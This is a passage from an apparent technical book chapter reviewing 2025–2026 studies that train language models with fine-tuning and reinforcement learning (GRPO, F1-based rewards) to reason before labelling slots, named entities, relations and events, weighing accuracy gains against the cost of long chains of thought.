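In most of the labelling experiments so far, researchers prompted models to reason but had not trained them to reason about labels. Since 2025, several research teams have trained models to write out reasoning steps for labelling slots, entities or relations. These models often score well, but the steps account for only part of the improvement.

### How the training works

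Developers usually train a reasoning model in two stages. First they fine-tune it to imitate examples that each contain a question, a chain of thought and an answer. Cobbe and colleagues used math solutions written by people, but a stronger model now often writes the chains.

In the second stage the model writes its own chains, and software scores the final answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a single loop in which the model generates the data for its own training. DeepSeek, the company behind the reasoning model R1, used a version called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and each output's reward is compared with the rest of the group. For output *i* with reward *rᵢ*, the advantage is

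$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of outputs and "std" is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the apple problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right output has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes all the tokens of the right output more likely, including its chain, and the tokens of the others less likely.

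Labels suit this method because software can compare them with the annotators' labels. But if all the outputs for an example get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. This happens often when only perfect answers are rewarded, because an output with three of four slots right gets the same reward as one with none right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three kinds of reward for question answering. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results in all three runs, even when exact match was also the evaluation metric. A reward based on word-level F1 worked better.

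The reward usually depends only on the answer, so the chain can be useless. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model trained on number puzzles whose entire chain for one puzzle was a sentence stating that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. If a model can already label a request without a chain, this kind of reward does little to improve its chains.

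### Slots in call-centre speech

Hacioglu, K E and Stolcke (2025), in *Slot Filling as a Reasoning Task for SpeechLLMs*, used only the first stage, fine-tuning on reasoning chains. Their models take recordings as input instead of text. The data came from about 31,000 scripted calls to banks, insurers, shops and telephone companies, and GPT-4o supplied the slot labels.

In one example, an agent confirms that a customer pays €30 a month, and the prompt lists five slots to fill. The direct answer is JSON with payment_frequency=monthly, payment_amount=€30 and "None" for the other three. The reasoned answer starts with a transcript of the recording, then lists "monthly" and "€30" as the informative phrases. It then assigns them to slots, with little explanation beyond the statement that each phrase fits the meaning of its slot.

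The researchers trained each of seven language models both ways. The table gives F1 × 100.

| Language model | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-following | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-following | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 56.5 | 69.4 |
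| Phi-4-mini reasoning | 66.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.7 | 60.5 |

Reasoning raised the scores of all four Llama models and lowered those of the other three models. Hacioglu and colleagues attribute this to size, arguing that small models lack the capacity for reasoning. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Llama model with 1 billion parameters gained 2 points while Qwen3 4B lost 12.

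Earlier training in reasoning didn't transfer well to slot labelling. The Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained the most, but it started lowest and finished 8 points below the base model it was built on. Hacioglu and colleagues suspect that training on math, logic and code had damaged its general language ability.

They then trained the two Qwen3 models on both kinds of answer together, with a tag in the prompt to select which kind to give.

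| Model | Training | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | One kind of answer | 75.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Both kinds | 78.8 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | One kind of answer | 64.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Both kinds | 68.2 | 69.6 |

With mixed training, Qwen3 4B reached the best score in the study, and it kept about three quarters of its gain over the original direct model when it wrote no chain. Xu and colleagues had found something similar in dialogue state tracking, where explanations helped during training and the model could skip them afterwards. However, the mixed dataset presumably contained more examples, and the researchers didn't train a direct model for the same length of time as a comparison.

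Reasoning about slots may also account for only part of the Llama models' gain. Systems for spoken requests have traditionally transcribed the speech and then labelled the text, as the same researchers note in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2025). The chain restores the transcription stage, so the model can label text, whereas the direct model has to go from sound to labels in one step. Hacioglu and colleagues didn't test a chain that contained only the transcript, so the other steps may have added little. Typed requests, such as the one for Luigi's, don't need transcribing.

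Partial matches counted as correct, so the results can't show whether reasoning helps with exact boundaries. GPT-4o made the labels, so a high score means agreement with GPT-4o, whose labels may contain mistakes and systematic biases.

### A reward for named entities

In *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both stages of training for ReasoningNER, a model that works on text. They took sentences from Pile-NER, an existing collection, and had DeepSeek-R1 relabel them with a chain of thought. They discarded examples in which the chain did not justify all the entities or the labels broke the required format. Another model, Qwen3 32B, then rated each remaining chain from 0 to 10, and they kept those that scored at least 9. This left 45,787 examples for fine-tuning.

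For reinforcement learning they used 4,703 examples from public datasets and drew 16 outputs for each. The reward was

$$R=10\times F_1+V$$

where *V* is 1 if the output has a valid format and uses only permitted entity types, and 0 otherwise.

The sentence "American Airlines is a unit of AMR Corp" contains two organisations. If the model returns "American Airlines" and "AMR" as organisations in valid JSON, the second span is too short, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. The reward is 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The table compares this output with three other invented ones. Huang and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

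| Output | F1 | *V* | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both organisations | 1.00 | 1 | 11.00 | +3.58 |
| American Airlines only | 0.67 | 1 | 7.67 | +0.25 |
| American Airlines and "AMR" | 0.50 | 1 | 6.00 | −1.42 |
| Both, but AMR Corp has the type "company", which isn't permitted | 0.50 | 0 | 5.00 | −2.42 |

The reward, like F1 itself, is higher when the model omits AMR Corp than when it marks the name with a wrong boundary, so training may push the model to omit entities whose boundaries are uncertain.

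ReasoningNER, which has 8 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 72.4 on seven test sets, compared with 60.1 for prompted GPT-4. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newer Qwen3 8B, a general reasoning model of the same size and family as ReasoningNER, scored 65.4 without ReasoningNER's training.

The seven test sets cover films, restaurants, artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science. The restaurant set is the closest to a booking assistant's work. ReasoningNER scored 56.8 on it, below GPT-4 (59.7) and Qwen3 8B (57.4). A later version, trained on 20 datasets that included examples from the restaurant set, scored 81.4, so examples of its labelling conventions helped far more than practice at reasoning about other kinds of text.

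Two rows in the published results use different test data from the rest, processed by the team that built B²NER, an earlier system. On this data, B²NER scored 64.6 and ReasoningNER 77.3. These scores can be compared fairly with each other, but not with GPT-4's 60.1, which comes from the other version of the test data. The change of test data alone raised ReasoningNER's average by 5 points and its restaurant score by 11, almost as much as its lead over GPT-4.

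### Better labels or better reasoning

Huang and colleagues also trained a version with 1.7 billion parameters one step at a time. The table gives its average F1 on the same seven sets.

| Training | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | 31.9 | |
| Fine-tuned on the original Pile-NER labels | 40.3 | +8.4 |
| Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's labels, without chains | 60.6 | +20.3 |
| Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's labels, with chains | 63.0 | +2.4 |
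| Same, then reinforcement learning | 65.1 | +2.1 |

Huang and colleagues' full method added 33.2 points, of which 28.7 came from ordinary fine-tuning on labels. Replacing the old labels with better ones did more than everything else combined. Having the model write a chain of thought before its answer added 2.4 points. By their own figures, a model that only matches patterns achieves most of the improvement if its training labels are good, although they present their model as a move from pattern matching to explicit reasoning.

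Chains of thought may still have helped to produce good training data, even though they helped the finished model only a little. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain before it labelled each sentence, and the researchers used the chains to filter out doubtful examples. The study did not test whether this improved the labels, because it did not compare them with labels from the same model without reasoning or without the filter.

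The 2.1-point gain from reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret. That stage added 4,703 new examples with labels from public datasets, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. Fine-tuning on the same examples without a reward would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of reinforcing the model's chains of thought.

### Rewards without written chains

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model that writes no chain of thought. In *ProUIE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B to extract entities, relations and events and output only JSON. They then applied GRPO with rewards based mostly on F1, plus smaller rewards for finding the right types and penalties for missing or surplus items.

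| Task | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Relations | 68.3 | 71.2 |
| Events | 58.5 | 61.7 |

The gain was about 3 points on each task, slightly more than reinforcement learning added to the small version of ReasoningNER. One example in the paper shows the kind of error this stage can fix. In a sentence mentioning rules that "encode basic syntactic knowledge", the model returned "basic syntactic knowledge" as one end of the relation before this stage and "syntactic knowledge" afterwards. Whether to include "basic" is a matter of convention, and a reward calculated from the annotators' spans can teach the model which convention they prefer.

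Liu and colleagues' model averaged 66.1 on the same seven subjects that Huang and colleagues tested. With Huang and colleagues' chains, another Qwen3 4B model averaged 69.0. The two teams used very different training data, so the difference of about 3 points is only a rough guide to how much chains help. It is close to the 2.4-point difference in the 1.7B experiment.

Event extraction is harder than finding entities, because the model has to find the word that signals an event, choose the event's type, and label everyone and everything involved. In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this with six rewards. The rewards cover F1, valid format, whether each phrase occurs in the text, whether the model returns too many items or too few, and whether spans are too long. The model returns its answer as Python code, apparently without a chain of thought.

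The trained model's average F1 over seven datasets was 30.8, compared with 25.6 for the best earlier method. Models prompted with exemplars scored far lower: 9.5 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, 9.2 for GPT-4o and 9.5 for the much newer GPT-5.4, so neither built-in reasoning nor two years of general progress made much difference. Removing the descriptions of the event types lowered the trained model's score from 30.8 to 22.6.

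Adjali and colleagues also had to deal with groups of outputs that all earn the same reward. Each training prompt lists the correct event type and several irrelevant ones. The researchers used a different set of irrelevant types for each output in a group, so that the choice was harder for some outputs than for others. Without this variation, the score was 22.5, even with all six rewards.

The error counts confirm the worry that the added rewards make the model too cautious. Compared with rewarding only F1 and format, each additional reward reduced the number of surplus arguments (the participants and other details of an event) by at least 2,000 but increased the number of missing arguments by between 430 and 2,422. The combined method performed best overall, but a booking assistant trained this way might miss the party size more often.

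### New labels with written definitions

Training a model to reason before labelling has looked most useful when the model meets labels it hasn't seen in training. In *R1-RE*, Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to reason before choosing the relation between two entities already marked in the sentence. Their prompt contains the annotators' guide, which defines every relation and explains difficult cases. The reward was 3 for the right relation, −0.5 for a wrong one and −3 for an invalid format.

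The experiments used two datasets with different relations, the public SemEval and MDKG, a private dataset about mental illness. The table compares training the model to reason before labelling with fine-tuning the same model to answer directly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Direct answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | SemEval | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| MDKG | MDKG | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| SemEval | MDKG | 49.8 | 65.8 |
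| MDKG | SemEval | 51.3 | 66.5 |

The direct model was slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but the reasoning model was better by 15 or 16 points on the other dataset. On MDKG, the reasoning model matched GPT-4o at 65.9 percent. Dai and colleagues report that early in training the reasoning model wrote short chains and jumped to an answer, but later it compared several candidate relations with the definitions in the guide.

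Ashok and Lipton's explanations also helped more when the prompt included a definition. Checking a sentence against an unfamiliar guide takes several steps, and a model no longer needs them once it has learned a dataset's conventions in training.

But the two models differ in their training as well as their chains, because one learned from rewards and the other from correct answers. Adjali and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks better than fine-tuning did. A model trained with rewards to answer directly, as in *ProUIE*, might therefore have kept part of the 15-point advantage, but Dai and colleagues didn't include such a model. They also left the harder job of finding the entities mostly for future work.

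*MORE-R1* (2026) extends the approach to images. It trains a model to work out how an object in a picture relates to a name in the accompanying text, using a fixed template of six steps. The model receives one reward for following the template and another for choosing the right one of 21 relations, but none for the content of the steps.

### Thinking on and off

In *Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline*, Solovev and Lasser (2026) tested the effect of reasoning on extraction by running a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with thinking on and off, keeping the prompt the same. The model extracted relations between politicians, companies and institutions from 110 German news articles, using 102 relation types. F1 was 31.01 with thinking and 30.96 without.

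This was a single run on one language, and exact-match F1 is a strict measure when there are 102 labels. Gains on some relations could also have cancelled out losses on others. Still, the measured effect was almost zero for a large recent model on a realistic task. Solovev and Lasser then processed 800,000 Austrian and Polish articles using a smaller model with thinking off.

Clearer instructions helped much more. In a separate test on 20 Polish articles, adding definitions of all the relations and hints about which entity comes first raised F1 from 37.1 to 47.8. Having the model then check its own claims against the article raised F1 to 50.2. The check increased precision from 55.8 to 72.1 percent but lowered recall by about 3 points. Checking is also a kind of reasoning, but it happens after extraction and addresses a narrow question.

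*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports a similar result for classification. It tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard disease codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking didn't improve accuracy and often lowered it. As with other factual questions, thinking can't supply a code that the model doesn't know. Fine-tuning on direct answers reduced the share of malformed codes from about 20 percent to 0.4 percent for one set of questions.

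### What the extra tokens cost

In the tumour study, thinking took 8 to 37 seconds per question, more than 100 times as long as a direct answer, so the researchers could run it on only a tenth of their test data.

Chains from trained models can be just as wasteful. Huang and colleagues print their model's output for a ten-word sentence, "Attorney General John Ashcroft, for example, is a career politician." The correct answer is one person, John Ashcroft. The chain runs to more than 300 words. It returns several times to whether "Attorney General" could be an organisation, brings up the Department of Justice, which the sentence doesn't mention, and confirms the same answer more than once. Huang and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method, especially for long documents.

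Training can make chains longer. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the average output grew from about 200 tokens to 500 on one dataset and 1,000 on the other, though the answer is a single label. In *ProUIE*, Liu and colleagues instead shortened the output by training their model to leave empty fields out of its JSON, which cut a typical list of relations from about 70 tokens to 13.

Long chains are easier to justify when the model needs them to use other information. In the entity-linking experiments by Pengpun and colleagues, the reasoning models wrote about 1,500 tokens between searches. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with search did about as well overall as an instruction-following model twice its size without search, and 5 to 7 points better on rare entities.

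One way to limit the drawbacks of chain-of-thought reasoning is to train a model to answer with or without it, and to use it only where it helps. Hacioglu and colleagues' tags let a developer choose between the two modes. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes a document-reading model that selects the mode itself. In the paper's examples, the model extracts information directly and reasons first only for questions that involve logic or analysis.

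For this to work, the training data has to contain both answers with reasoning and direct answers. In the tumour study, the Qwen3 models stopped writing out any reasoning after fine-tuning on direct answers, even with thinking mode switched on. Huang and colleagues used a mixture when they trained on 20 entity datasets. They had a model write chains for the training sentences, kept the chains that led to correct labels, and left the other sentences without one. Their model averaged 85.2, compared with 84.8 for UniNER, an older model that doesn't write chains. Huang and colleagues credit the chains, but they didn't train a version without them, and the 0.4-point lead could easily come from the newer base model.

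### Extracting first and calculating afterwards

The strongest models of late 2026 seem to need little reasoning to extract plainly stated facts. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested them on documents in which up to 1,000 events change a state the model must track. In one condition, the model reasoned through the whole document. In the other, it only extracted the events, and a separate register tracked the state. The table shows how many of the five longest documents each model got right.

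| Model | Reasoning alone | Extraction and register |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 5 |

All seven models extracted every event correctly, and only GPT-6 Luna used any reasoning tokens. Keeping track of the state was the hard part. With reasoning alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 3,100 tokens for 100 events and 27,700 for 1,000. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved all five long documents by reasoning, taking 162 seconds and costing 58 cents per document.

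Extraction was much faster but not always much cheaper. For GPT-6.2 Sol, it cut the time by a factor of 17, but the cost per document fell only from 13.8 to 12.9 cents. The test used only five documents per length, and the events were probably easier to label than real requests, since the models made no mistakes. But the result fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps mostly help models carry out calculations, which a program does better.

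A booking assistant could divide its work in the same way. When the user booking a table at Luigi's accepts half past eight and adds that her sister is coming too, the model would extract the new time and one more guest, and ordinary software would change the party size from four to five.
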